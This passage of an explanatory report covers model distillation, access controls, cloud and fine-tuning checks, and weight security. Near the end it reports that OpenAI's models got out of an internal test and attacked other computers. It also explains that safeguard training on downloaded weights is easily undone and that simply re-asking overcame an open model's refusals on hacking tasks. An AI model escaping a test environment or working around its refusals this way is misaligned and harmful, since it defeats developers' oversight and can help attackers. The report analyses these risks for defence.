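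The advisory's claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 is also disputed. In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, says he thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to have affected K3. Anthropic's September report, published the same week as the advisory, says only one distillation case involved Fable or Mythos-class models, and it describes Zhipu as the company targeting Fable. The agencies may have information that Anthropic left out, but they have not published it.

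They are more careful about the Chinese state's role. They say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but don't claim that Beijing ordered them. SecureWorld notes that they present no direct evidence even of awareness.

The advisory recommends that American companies look for suspicious accounts and usage patterns, share what they find with one another and with cloud platforms, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Sharing information would help because Zhipu could switch from one company's model to another's without either company seeing the whole campaign. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) also favoured sharing intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse, because both measures protect against other threats too. She warned that some other ways of preventing distillation might be counterproductive, for example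 by making American companies less competitive or by diverting resources from defending against threats such as hacking and disloyal staff.

Altering a suspected distiller's answers is the most controversial recommendation, because the company would not tell the customer. A distiller who knew about the change could look for another route. But The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that a wrongly flagged customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. A banned customer would at least know to appeal. A hospital's software supplier that sends many similar requests might just conclude that the model had become less reliable.

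The idea has some experimental support. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes training two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on a teacher model's altered reasoning. Both students did worse than with the unaltered reasoning. When the researchers instead told the teacher to write unhelpful reasoning, the students stayed within 3 per cent of the unaltered result, so a crude version of this defence may achieve almost nothing. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) warns that in AI security, stronger, adaptive attackers later broke many defences that had worked against fixed attacks, and it considers distillation defences to be at a similar early stage.

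### Who counted, and what do the accused reply?

Nearly all the public figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Anthropic also supports US limits on selling advanced chips to China, and the quick progress of Chinese models looks like evidence that those limits have failed. In its February disclosure, Anthropic argued that this progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and that distillation on this scale also needs advanced chips. It concluded that distillation strengthens the case for export controls.

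The counts may still be right, but outsiders can't check them or the attribution, because only Anthropic has the logs and it has not published them. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure, and that other companies confirmed some of what it saw. In DeepSeek's case, it says it traced accounts to particular researchers. OpenAI similarly accused DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025 but declined to give Fortune (2025) details of its evidence.

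Other evidence makes it very plausible that Chinese developers distill American models. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, reviewed dozens of Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 and found evidence of how Chinese organisations approach distillation. Chinese models also sometimes identify themselves as Claude in their output, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's text. Neither finding helps verify whether Alibaba was behind 151 million exchanges or half that number.

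The practice is common outside China too. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) cites Elon Musk's court testimony that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally do this to each other. According to Anthropic, the Chinese campaigns differ in their size and their use of false accounts.

The accused companies have said very little. Alibaba had not answered Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the paper reported the June accusation, and none of the six companies in the advisory responded to requests for comment. Their silence does not amount to an admission, particularly since a company that might face sanctions may have other reasons to stay quiet.

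The Chinese government has denied the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called the White House's April memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In September an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. About a week later, China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models. None of these replies addresses particular accounts or figures.

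Chinese commentators have mostly attacked the accusers' motives. Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at SenseTime, told Global Times that distillation was a standard industry technique and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". Less than three months later, Anthropic named SenseTime itself. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the White House memo is meant to keep access to frontier AI, and the competition around it, in line with American interests. That may well be true, but the campaigns could still have happened.

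Sokhansanj objects instead to calling distillation "theft". A distiller doesn't break in and copy files, and AI companies have no obvious copyright in their models' answers. Using false accounts to get back in after a ban may well break American computer-crime law, so he wants governments to pursue the fraud, not the use of the answers. He also argued in July that distillers received only what an ordinary customer could see, and that there was no evidence they had obtained full private reasoning. Anthropic reported in September that several companies did obtain it. If so, his case against calling distillation theft of trade secrets is weaker, though his advice to concentrate on fraudulent access still makes sense.

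### What does a student model gain?

*The Distillation Game*, an experiment from May 2026, gives an idea of how much a model can learn from a few of another model's answers. It trained copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on worked solutions from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. It trained other copies on only the questions and final answers.

| Training data | Correct on school word problems (GSM8K) | Correct on harder problems (MATH) |
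|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Gemini's worked solutions | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Claude's worked solutions | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| GPT's worked solutions | 54.78% | 14.83% |

On the easier test, nearly all the benefit came from seeing the worked reasoning. This helps explain why distillers want a model's reasoning, and why Anthropic now gives customers a summary of it. On the harder test, training on the reasoning raised the student's score by 1 to 5 percentage points over training on final answers alone, and the small model was still not good at mathematics.

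Part of the large gain may come from learning to format answers. The untrained model scored below 1 per cent on school arithmetic, which suggests that it often failed to set out an answer in the expected form. Chinese companies start with far more capable student models that can already answer questions, so they probably have less to gain from this kind of training.

A second experiment, from November, used a stronger student and longer tasks. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student with 9 billion weights learned with help from a closed model and scored 59.8 on the researchers' own test. A version that learned only from its own successes scored 52.1, so the teacher added 7.7 points. The teacher-trained student, working alone, scored 30.3 on an outside benchmark, almost the same as the 30.6 scored by a larger model of its generation. The comparison with self-training is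 the useful one because a company that lost access to Claude would keep training in some other way.

Neither experiment involved a model near the frontier. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in programming, reasoning and the use of software tools from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It says it also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or hacking tasks even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over. This would be the strongest evidence for treating distillation as a security problem, but Anthropic's report gives no scores or description of the models, so others cannot repeat the work.

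### What would the companies lose without it?

In February, Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimated how much training data Anthropic's first figures implied. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. That is substantial compared with the 20 billion tokens in a similar set of example answers for Olmo 3, an open American model Lambert had worked on. He thought the data could meaningfully improve the two companies' models but doubted that it was a crucial factor. Outputs from a strong model sometimes make a model trained on them worse, and finding out which outputs help is a research problem in itself.

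He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. In July, Sokhansanj used the same figure to make a broader argument, that DeepSeek had made some of China's strongest models with far less distillation than its rivals. The September disclosure undermines that argument. Anthropic counted about 80 times as many exchanges from DeepSeek in 14 days of July, although some came from DeepSeek customers who didn't know they were using Claude. The earlier DeepSeek models may still have owed little to Claude, but DeepSeek can no longer be cited as a company that hardly distills.

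The best argument that distillation matters less than its scale suggests comes from how developers now train models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a model builder at the American company Zyphra, describes copied answers as a way to get started. The large gains come later, from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever worked. Because the model has to learn from its own attempts, somebody else's answers are of little use at this stage. DeepSeek showed with an early version of R1 that a model could learn to reason this way without copied examples, though less efficiently.

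The essay also points out that American companies pay human experts to write out solutions, and that China has plenty of experts too. Its author suspects Chinese companies distill because it is cheaper and easier. Zyphra also distills, which gives the author first-hand knowledge and a reason to see the practice as normal.

Lambert agrees that distillation now contributes less than it did. By mid-2026 he expected it to help most when a company enters a field where it is far behind, such as research-level physics, and needs good examples before its own training can begin. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. If a mid-sized open-weight model can do the job, a ban on using Claude removes only a convenience. The newsletter Interconnected likewise expects that losing access would be a temporary setback, worse for independent companies than for large ones with their own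 data.

These opinions are informed but incomplete. Reinforcement learning needs problems, grades and working software as well as model answers, and Anthropic says Chinese companies used Claude for those too. By its account, Alibaba used Claude to help build practice environments for its models, Zhipu used it to write tasks and judge results, and Xiaomi used it to reconstruct the settings in which programmers had worked. Lambert doubts that using Claude as a grader would have much effect and considers the numbers he had seen very small, but he wrote before the September figures.

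The research group Epoch AI looked in company accounts for independent evidence that some AI companies depend on the leading developers. A company that can learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments, so it should spend a larger share of its research computing budget on the final training run. MiniMax and Zhipu disclosed their spending when they went public, and Epoch compared it with estimates of what their released models had cost to train. MiniMax's share was relatively high, as expected, but Zhipu's was not. With only three companies in the comparison, Epoch called the result inconclusive.

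American officials have not settled on a view of how good the copies are. In the April memo, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that distilled models do not match the full performance of the original and only appear comparable on selected tests. He also argued that their abilities may not last as defences improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Lebovic (2026) replied the next day, in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, that the copies had fallen short a few months earlier but no longer always did, citing the hacking skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. If the memo is right, much of what leaks is a good imitation of Claude on familiar tasks. Lebovic's example shows that a model from a company accused of distillation can be strong, but it does not show that distillation was the reason.

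The evidence best fits a moderate view. Distillation probably saves these companies real time and money, especially on skills they have not yet developed themselves, but the claim that it is the core of their work remains unproven. If a company matches Claude at some task after eight months but would have needed ten without Claude's answers, distillation saved it two months. An outsider sees only the eight months it took. SCSP likewise notes that benchmark scores alone cannot show how much of the narrowing of the gap between American and Chinese models is due to distillation and how much to good engineering.

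Someone could estimate how much capability the copied answers add by training the same strong model twice, once with those answers and once with the best substitute available for the same money. Sokhansanj wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to study the question before Congress passes stricter laws. The center could test open-weight models of a realistic size, and Anthropic could supply the kinds of exchanges it saw being copied.

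## Do subsidiaries, cloud platforms, contractors and fine-tuning services weaken the controls?

The distillation campaigns relied mostly on fraudulent accounts. A company that Anthropic bars can also reach Claude through a real subsidiary, a cloud contract or an employee's own subscription. People who overstay visas entered the country lawfully, so the border comparison suggested that many unauthorised users would also come through lawful routes like these.

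### How staff at Ant and ByteDance used Claude

In early July 2026 the Financial Times reported that staff at two large Chinese companies were using Claude. Ant Financial, which runs Alipay, gave employees corporate Claude accounts. Employees reached the accounts through the company's intranet, which connects to its Singapore entity, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, began letting engineers expense personal Claude subscriptions in 2026. It did not arrange access itself, and the engineers connected through VPNs. The newspaper's sources were five ByteDance employees and, for Ant, unnamed people familiar with the matter.

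Other companies used foreign subsidiaries to access Claude through cloud platforms, including Microsoft's Azure, according to *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026). These practices reportedly broke no American or Chinese law, but they all breached Anthropic's terms.

Ten months earlier, Anthropic had extended its ban to Chinese-owned companies abroad to stop access like Ant's. It said then that some groups were still getting in through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries, Free Malaysia Today reported. Qian writes in ChinaTalk that the change closed this loophole. It did on paper, but Ant's staff apparently kept using Claude from a Singapore entity that the new rule excluded. This is what Czaika and de Haas call an implementation gap.

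ByteDance's scheme is a small piece of evidence against the prediction that organised middlemen replace individuals. ByteDance could easily have paid a middleman, but it reimbursed engineers who got access individually.

Anthropic responded by looking harder for signs of Chinese use, such as the time zone on a user's computer, and by acting against transfer stations. The time zone is a weak clue in Ant's case because Shanghai and Singapore keep the same time, although the name of the time zone setting might distinguish them.

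Claude Code was also checking whether people were using it from China. *Alibaba is banning its workers from using Claude Code* (Hale, 2026) reported that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the tool, citing security concerns. The staff ban helped enforce Anthropic's own ban, which was meant to keep Alibaba out. But Anthropic says the distillation campaign it attributes to Alibaba ran until July.

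In its reply to the Financial Times, Anthropic called itself the only frontier AI company that refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled companies wherever they are incorporated, according to The Free Press Journal. A week later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* that both companies said they supply the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The sales are legal, even though the Pentagon lists all three parent companies among firms it accuses of links to the Chinese military.

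An Alibaba programmer in Singapore can therefore be authorised to use GPT but not Claude. This weakens the practical case for Anthropic's ownership rule, since the companies it excludes can lawfully buy a comparable model from a competitor. The rule still has some value because OpenAI and Google restrict use from mainland China. A sale to a Singapore office does not entitle thousands of colleagues in Hangzhou to use the account.

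### Who checks a cloud customer?

Many businesses buy Claude through a cloud platform because they already have a contract, billing and security arrangements there. Anthropic then delegates part of the work of checking who gets access to the platform. Three jobs that Anthropic does itself for its direct customers may go to different companies.

| Where the customer buys Claude | Who admits the customer | Who handles the requests | Who can cut the customer off |
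|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon, which keeps its records of Fable traffic from Anthropic | Amazon |
| Microsoft Foundry, on Azure | Microsoft, in countries Anthropic supports | Anthropic, on Azure's computers | Microsoft, and presumably Anthropic |

To use Anthropic's models on Azure, Microsoft's customers need a billing account in a country where Anthropic sells them and one of certain large-company subscriptions. Microsoft excludes students, free trials, accounts using start-up credits, and subscriptions bought through its resellers. These exclusions should stop a transfer station from running on free Azure credits, as Okta found one doing elsewhere.

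These checks do much less to stop a Chinese company with an office in Singapore, which has an acceptable billing country and may well be a large, reliable customer. The Financial Times finding about Azure is what one would expect when access depends on country and subscription type.

Microsoft says that Anthropic runs the model and processes the data on Azure, so Anthropic has at least a chance of noticing strange behaviour. Anthropic gets less information from Amazon. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, keeps all requests to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with their answers, for up to 30 days. Automated systems search these records for abuse, and Amazon's staff may review anything flagged, but Amazon does not share the records with the model's developer. If Amazon suspects a violation, it emails the customer, and it can suspend a customer who breaks the terms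 or doesn't reply.

When Fable 5 launched in June, Amazon's customers had to switch on a setting that let AWS share their data with Anthropic. Amazon's later terms give customers more privacy, but they mean that if a company splits its traffic between Bedrock and Anthropic's own API, neither Amazon nor Anthropic sees the whole pattern. This is one reason the American security agencies' advice to share information with cloud platforms makes sense.

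Anthropic can still have a model withdrawn altogether. InfoQ (2026) reported that on 12 June, after the Commerce Department's order, Anthropic asked Amazon to revoke access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every Bedrock user. Removing one bad customer is harder, because Anthropic first has to learn from Amazon that the customer exists.

Model aggregators put another company between the developer and the user. An aggregator such as OpenRouter sells many developers' models through a single account, often to companies that build apps for their own customers. The app company may be the only one of the three that knows who typed the question. OpenRouter handles this by contract, requiring its customers to promise not to let their own users get around the limits on what it calls Restricted Models. Until OpenRouter corrected a typing error in May 2026, the clause had customers agreeing that they "will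 now allow" such access, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms. Probably nobody took the wording literally, but the error suggests that a clause like this can do little unless somebody checks what the customers' users are doing.

### What an airline pays for a mistake

States also delegate border checks to private companies. An airline must check passengers' passports and visas before departure, and if it brings someone without the right papers, it may have to fly the person back and pay a fine. A 2001 European Union directive lets member states choose between several scales of penalty, one of which is a maximum fine of at least €5,000 per passenger.

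The fine gives the airline a reason to enforce a rule it did not write. Suppose one passenger in 1,000 has no valid papers and the airline pays €5,000 for each one it carries. Without checks, the fines would average €5 per passenger, so a €1 check that catches most passengers without valid papers would save the airline money.

A cloud platform may have a financial incentive not to check who owns its customers. Suppose one business customer in 1,000 belongs to an excluded Chinese group, and each such customer brings in $50,000 of profit a year. With no fine, a perfect ownership check would cost the platform an average of $50 a year in lost profit per customer, plus the cost of checking. The platform still has some reasons to check, such as protecting its reputation and its relationship with Anthropic. Their contract, which is not public, may also contain penalties.

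In June the US government threatened to punish Anthropic, the developer. Some members of Congress want the law to cover cloud access more directly. A sponsor of the Remote Access Security Act, quoted by Fortune (2026), cited Alibaba's use of Claude as an example of an adversary exploiting a gap in export controls. The bill would resemble an airline fine only if the Commerce Department used its new power to penalize platforms for their mistakes.

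An airline that fears a fine has good reason to refuse anyone whose papers look doubtful, because check-in staff cannot decide whether somebody is a refugee. Fines would probably make cloud companies overcautious too. They might turn away every firm with a Chinese shareholder, including those that Anthropic's 50 per cent rule allows. American law eases this problem a little for airlines by letting officials reduce or waive a fine if the airline screened its passengers properly. A similar rule for platforms would have to define a reasonable ownership check, which would be useful in itself.

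### Accounts that leave no record

Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider deletes their requests and its answers after processing them. Banks, hospitals and law firms like this because their requests may contain client secrets. The provider can still run a classifier on each request as it arrives, but because it keeps no record, it misses patterns that appear only across many requests, such as one customer sending similar requests hundreds of times.

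Anthropic decided this was too risky for its most capable models. From 9 June 2026 it required data to be retained for 30 days for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks and espionage campaigns can be seen only by looking across many requests. Consumers noticed no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

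Longer records can help to catch the use of stolen credentials. In September, Anthropic described how suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took a victim's AI keys from the victim's software suppliers. They then used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. To the provider, those requests appeared to come from a legitimate business customer.

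Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use a model that kept their data. On 19 August, OpenAI promised to continue offering zero retention for frontier models. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system, then in testing, that looks for patterns across requests while the content stays on computers the customer controls. OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of a suspected problem, which they can use to decide whether to act against the account. Under its developer terms, OpenAI can still make particular models ineligible for zero retention.

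Anthropic announced its own version in September, after working with more than 100 customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the records sit in the customer's own cloud account. Automated systems search them for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop hacking or biological capabilities, and for signs of stolen keys. Alerts go straight to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Anthropic doesn't mention getting a separate signal like the one OpenAI gets.

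That works well when the customer is the victim, since a bank whose key has been stolen wants to know and will cancel it. But if the customer is the culprit, the warning goes to the people who are breaking the rules. The list of things the system looks for also doesn't include resale or a hidden Chinese owner. Anthropic is presumably relying on the kind of customer it admits, since the group that helped design the system included America's largest banks, which are unlikely to be running transfer stations.

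Until the new system is ready, eligible customers have zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 again. On Bedrock this lasts until 31 December 2026. Anthropic's strict rule held for only about three months before the company exempted the customers who objected most. Its reasons for the rule still apply to those customers, although they may be among the least likely to misuse the model on purpose.

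### The Mythos Preview incident

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first of its restricted Mythos models. The company gave access to 11 named outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to around 40 other organisations. Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that unauthorised users had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

Anthropic confirmed only part of this. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through the computer systems that one of its outside vendors uses to work with Anthropic. It had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or spread beyond that vendor, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

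Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online chat group, who collect information about unreleased models, had used Mythos regularly for two weeks. They showed the reporters screenshots and a live demonstration. Someone who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors seems to have helped them get in. The group said it was curious about the model, and Bloomberg reported that its members had not used Mythos for cyberattacks.

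Nobody has suggested that the group obtained the weights, although headlines called this a leak of the model, so Anthropic could in principle shut the group out. But shortly after the report, Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in or whether it had removed them, as VKTR noted. It was also unclear which vendor was involved, according to Jungco in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*.

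Anthropic does not seem to have published the result of its investigation. The closest it has come is a statement in its September misuse report that it had found no malicious hacking activity on Fable or Mythos. The report covers activity Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The statement is consistent with the group's claim that it was merely curious, but Anthropic does not mention the group in that passage and had apparently missed the group for the first two weeks.

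David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought a leak was "bound to happen". He estimated that thousands of people at the partner companies could use Mythos, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reported. The arithmetic supports him. If each of n people independently has a probability p of sharing access, the chance that at least one does so is

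1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 4,000 people each have a 1 in 2,000 chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 86 per cent. With 400 equally trustworthy people, it is about 18 per cent.

Lindner went further and said that if a random chat group could get in, China already had. That doesn't follow, because one contractor's carelessness shows only that outsiders could get in that day, not who else did. A capable intelligence service would certainly have had a motive to try, though.

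Tying each request to a named person would lower the risk. Microsoft says customers can use Mythos Preview on Azure only by signing in through their own identity system, not with ordinary API keys. People can still share a sign-in, but the employer then knows whose sign-in it was.

The incident also qualifies the earlier finding that a short list of partners is a strong barrier to resellers, because an employee of one contractor apparently helped outsiders get past it.

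### Fine-tuning services

Training by a customer can weaken a model's safeguards, so providers try to control who may train it, on what data, and whether they may use the result.

In May 2025, OpenAI launched reinforcement fine-tuning, a service that trains a model by grading its attempts at a task, and admitted only organisations that had verified their identity. Microsoft, which sells customised versions of OpenAI's models on Azure, screens the customer's examples before training and stops the job if it finds too much harmful material. After training, it simulates conversations with the new model and blocks its release if too many answers are harmful. OpenAI's developer guide described a similar test in 2025, with a pass mark in each of 13 categories.

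These tests detect only the kinds of harm they cover. Microsoft's 2025 guidance listed violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. Those categories suit a customer-service chatbot, but they leave out hacking and biological weapons, the main worries about a model like Mythos. A pass mark also allows some harmful answers by design, because a provider that blocked every model after one bad answer would have few customers.

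The simplest control on fine-tuning is not to offer it. Google stopped offering it through the Gemini API in May 2025, when it retired the last model there that supported it, but kept selling it on its business cloud. Nothing suggests that misuse was the reason. Anthropic has offered less fine-tuning than its rivals. In 2024 it let customers fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku, then its smallest model, through Amazon Bedrock. Microsoft's guide to the newer Claude models on Azure covers deployment, tools and document handling, but not fine-tuning.

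Apart from research studies, there seems to be no published case of a criminal or a state using a provider's paid fine-tuning service to undo a model's safeguards. Anthropic's misuse reports are unlikely to include one, because the company sells very little fine-tuning. The lack of cases is not very surprising, because customers have to give the provider their payment details and training examples, whereas a criminal can retrain an open-weight model in private.

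### Overstays or false papers?

Taken broadly, the prediction about lawful gates is correct for use of closed models. Ant's corporate accounts, ByteDance's subscriptions, the cloud contracts and the fraudulent accounts all provided access through official channels. But this is a weak test, because anyone without a closed model's weights has to use an official channel.

A visa overstay is a narrower case, because the traveller was entitled to enter. Some unauthorised users of Claude also started with authorised access. One example is a subscriber in London who pays for a plan and then splits it among strangers. The contractor in the Mythos case may be another, if the job gave that person lawful access. Ant's Singapore accounts would be a third if Ant opened them before the rule changed in September 2025, but the Financial Times findings do not establish when it opened them.

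ByteDance's engineers, by contrast, were never entitled to access, because Anthropic does not allow people in China to use its services. The VPN hid their location. The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba also disguised users who were not entitled to access. Both cases resemble entering a country on false papers.

The only large published counts, Anthropic's figures for distillation, are mostly of this second kind. No comparable figures exist for subsidiaries, cloud customers or subscribers who share their plans. Border officials can spot a visitor who arrived by air and overstayed because the departure record is missing. A provider has no record of when an honest customer becomes a reseller, and with zero data retention it may have no record of the customer's requests either.

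Anthropic also found the fraudulent accounts because it was looking for distillation, so the mix of known cases partly reflects where it searched. Still, those cases give little support to the idea that most unauthorised users start out as honest customers. This matters for the choice of controls, because an identity check at sign-up would not stop the equivalent of a visa overstayer, who signs up truthfully and misuses access later, but it could stop many of the people who sign up with false identities.

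## Do model weights escape by theft or by open release?

Developers published nearly all the model weights that people can download, and a few were leaked. As of early December 2026, no leading AI company seems to have publicly confirmed the theft of a closed model's weights.

### Two leaks

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to a copy on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people were already sharing the files on a peer-to-peer network. By mid-March hobbyists were running the smallest model on laptops. In July Meta let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2.

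In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a website where people share models. Other users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of models from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that Miqu was one of the company's older models and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that can help a company trace a file but can't retrieve it once other people have copied it.

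Neither leak required a break-in, because Meta and Mistral had both given the files to outsiders. In Mistral's case, at least, someone with lawful access passed them on, which is closer to overstaying a visa than to entering on false papers. The two leaks are therefore a poor guide to how well a company protects weights it never shares.

### Has anyone stolen a leading model?

The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. A spy agency that had copied a model would have good reason to keep quiet, and the company might not know, or might know and not tell the public. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read staff discussions about the company's technology. OpenAI told its employees and board, but the public learned of it from the New York Times in July 2024.

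Outsiders have since broken into OpenAI again, this time to test its security. Researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used Claude to help them break in and reached private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). A careful company stores model weights separately from private code and guards them more closely, but the test shows that skilled outsiders can get partway into the company's systems.

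News reports of models "escaping" refer to something other than the theft or open release of weights. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how Hugging Face detected an automated attack on its systems in July, and how OpenAI then revealed that its own models had carried it out. The models had got out of an internal test and into other people's computers. A model can do this while its weights stay on the developer's machines, just as a hacker can attack a computer in another country.

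### Five levels of protection

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers that each should usually stop. Discussions of weight theft usually use this scale.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
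| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below level 3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both below that level. The difference matters because a company below level 3 may not keep out a well-organised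 criminal gang. By either account, neither company could reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government.

This roughly matches what Anthropic has said. When it adopted a stricter security standard in May 2025, it said the standard was meant to stop attackers without state backing, and that it did not expect the standard to stop the most sophisticated state programmes. The Mythos models, which are skilled at hacking, came a year later.

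The resources listed in the table may also be out of date. If one person with a strong AI model can do work that used to take ten experienced hackers, someone with a level 2 budget becomes a level 3 threat. Hacktron's use of Claude against OpenAI is a small sign of this.

### Limits on outgoing data

The size of model weights makes them harder to steal. The files of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026, take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, or about as much as a few hundred high-definition films. A company can therefore hinder theft by limiting how much data leaves the computers that hold the weights, which Anthropic said in May 2025 it had begun to do.

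If a model's weights take up 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) and the company lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave, a thief who used the entire allowance would need 100 days to copy the weights. Copying Kimi K3 at the same rate would take 140 days.

The delay is useful only if the company might notice the theft while it is happening. If it has a 5 per cent chance of noticing on any given day, a thief who needs one day to take everything has a 95 per cent chance of getting away with it, while one who needs 100 days has a 0.6 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰⁰). But weights can be compressed, as Miqu's were, with some loss of quality. Compressing the files to a quarter of their size would shorten the 100-day theft to 25 days and raise the thief's chance to 28 per cent.

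A low limit on outgoing data is also hard to set for a computer that has to answer customers. A 700-word answer is about 4 kilobytes, so 10 gigabytes is enough for 2.5 million answers. A service that sends 250 million answers a day needs a terabyte, and a limit that high would allow someone to copy the model out in a day. The company would have to set limits on each machine, or check that the outgoing data consists of answers. No limit on network traffic would stop an employee who walks out with a disk, which is why RAND's levels also cover physical routes.

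### Every copy adds risk

A popular model has to run in many places. Suppose a company keeps its weights at 20 sites, and each site independently has a 1 per cent chance of a leak in any year. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 per cent,

and over five years it is 63 per cent. With five sites, it would be 5 per cent a year. The arithmetic is the same as for the thousands of people who could use Mythos Preview, any one of whom might have shared it.

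Real sites are not independent. If they all run the same software, a single flaw could open every one of them, and closing 15 sites would then help much less than the formula implies. RAND still recommended keeping weights on a few closely watched systems and reducing the number of people with access.

That advice conflicts with how AI companies make money. They want their models on several cloud platforms, close to customers, and their researchers need to experiment on the weights every day. *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), from the Israeli news site ynet, notes that stronger security could cost the companies dearly. A company that isolated its weights well enough to reach level 5 might fall behind one that didn't, so each has a reason to wait for a government to require it of all of them.

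### Moonshot breaks no rules

When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, it promised to publish the weights by 27 July, and TechInformed confirms that it later published them. The release did not result from a security failure. Moonshot had made the model and could lawfully give it away, even if distillation from Claude had contributed to it. The American licence rule for weights would have exempted open weights had it taken effect. Open release is therefore less a leak of controlled weights than an alternative source of similar capabilities, available to anyone.

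Publishing a model's weights is permanent, unlike most other ways of giving access. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off in June and bring it back with a new classifier. Moonshot can stop selling access to K3 and delete its own files, but other people's copies will keep working. If someone discovers next year that K3 is dangerous in some unexpected way, Moonshot can publish a safer version, but people with bad intentions can keep using the original.

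Downloading a model also removes most of its safeguards. Classifiers and account bans work only on traffic that passes through the developer's service, so they don't apply when someone runs the model privately. The model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but that training works by changing the weights, so anyone who has the weights can undo it. Doing so takes far less computing power than it took to create the model's abilities.

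Undoing a model's safeguards used to take time and expertise. It has recently become much easier and more popular, and the developers have no idea how people use the altered models, NPR reported in Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Some attackers may not need to alter anything. When Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested DeepSeek's open V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model refused only occasionally, and asking again a few times was enough to overcome a refusal, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

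### How far behind are open models?

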